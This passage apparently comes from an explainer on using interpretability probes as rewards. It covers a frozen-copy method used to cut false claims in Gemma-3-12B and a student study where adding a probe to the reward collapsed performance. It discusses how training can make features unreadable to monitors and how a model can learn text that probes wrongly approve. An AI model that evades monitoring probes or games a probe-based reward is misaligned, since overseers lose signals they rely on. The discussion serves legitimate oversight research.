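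On this view, the risk depends on how training uses the measure. Training tends to find the easiest way to reach a low loss. If the model can learn the task without the unwanted feature, a correction only has to make doing so easier than the alternatives, as concept ablation fine-tuning does in some tasks. If the probe is frozen during training, researchers can still train a new one afterwards to look for the feature. Retraining the probe repeatedly during training may correct behaviour more effectively, but it also penalises every form of the feature that a probe can read, so a later probe may find nothing.

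Under a more conditional defence, the critics' objection holds for ordinary language models, where training can change the same activations that the monitor reads. The defence relies instead on a system that, unlike current language models, keeps its beliefs separate from its desires and updates its beliefs only to improve its predictions. A reward could then depend on the beliefs without directly training them to become unreadable. Human compassion may work like this, since believing that a distant friend is suffering is enough to cause distress. The separation would not make the system safe by itself, because the reward could still reinforce behaviour that the monitor misses.

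### A probe on a frozen copy

A developer can partly achieve this separation by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. They trained probes to identify doubtful claims and to assess whether the model had corrected or withdrawn them properly. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote the corrections and the frozen copy processed them. The probes' scores on the copy's activations formed the main part of the reward.

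The difference from a probe penalty lies in the gradient. With a penalty p(a), training can lower the score by changing the activations a directly. With a frozen copy, the gradient of the average reward is

average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes text y in response to prompt x, and r(y) is the reward for that text. The weights being trained affect only which texts the model writes. Changing its activations without changing the text can't improve the reward. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, gives this as the reason why the model learned to write better corrections and not to defeat the probes. The method still can't prevent the model from learning to write text that the probes wrongly approve.

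The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but the trained model accounted for only 10 percentage points of this without monitoring or corrections. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which discouraged further false claims. The same monitoring and corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 31%.

The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's. Goodfire concludes that the behaviour was far easier to change than the representations, but calls this "only a first data point". The result comes from a single run in which training put no direct pressure on the trained model's activations, so it can't show what such pressure would do.

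Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model had improved simply by becoming less informative. It had not, since the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6). Most scores on standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. One weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers. If it consistently misjudged some kinds of claims, the probes and the evaluation would have missed the same errors.

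Even an accurate probe can be a poor reward. In the student project *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.982, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

The frozen copy also can't be used directly to correct an image classifier. With Gemma, the copy could process new text generated by the model being trained. A classifier's input is a fixed image, so the frozen copy's activations for that image stay the same however training changes the classifier. A penalty computed from them would be constant and have no gradient. A penalty meant to reduce the classifier's reliance on a hospital marking has to depend on the network being trained, and the developer then needs the other tests to check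 whether the influence has gone.
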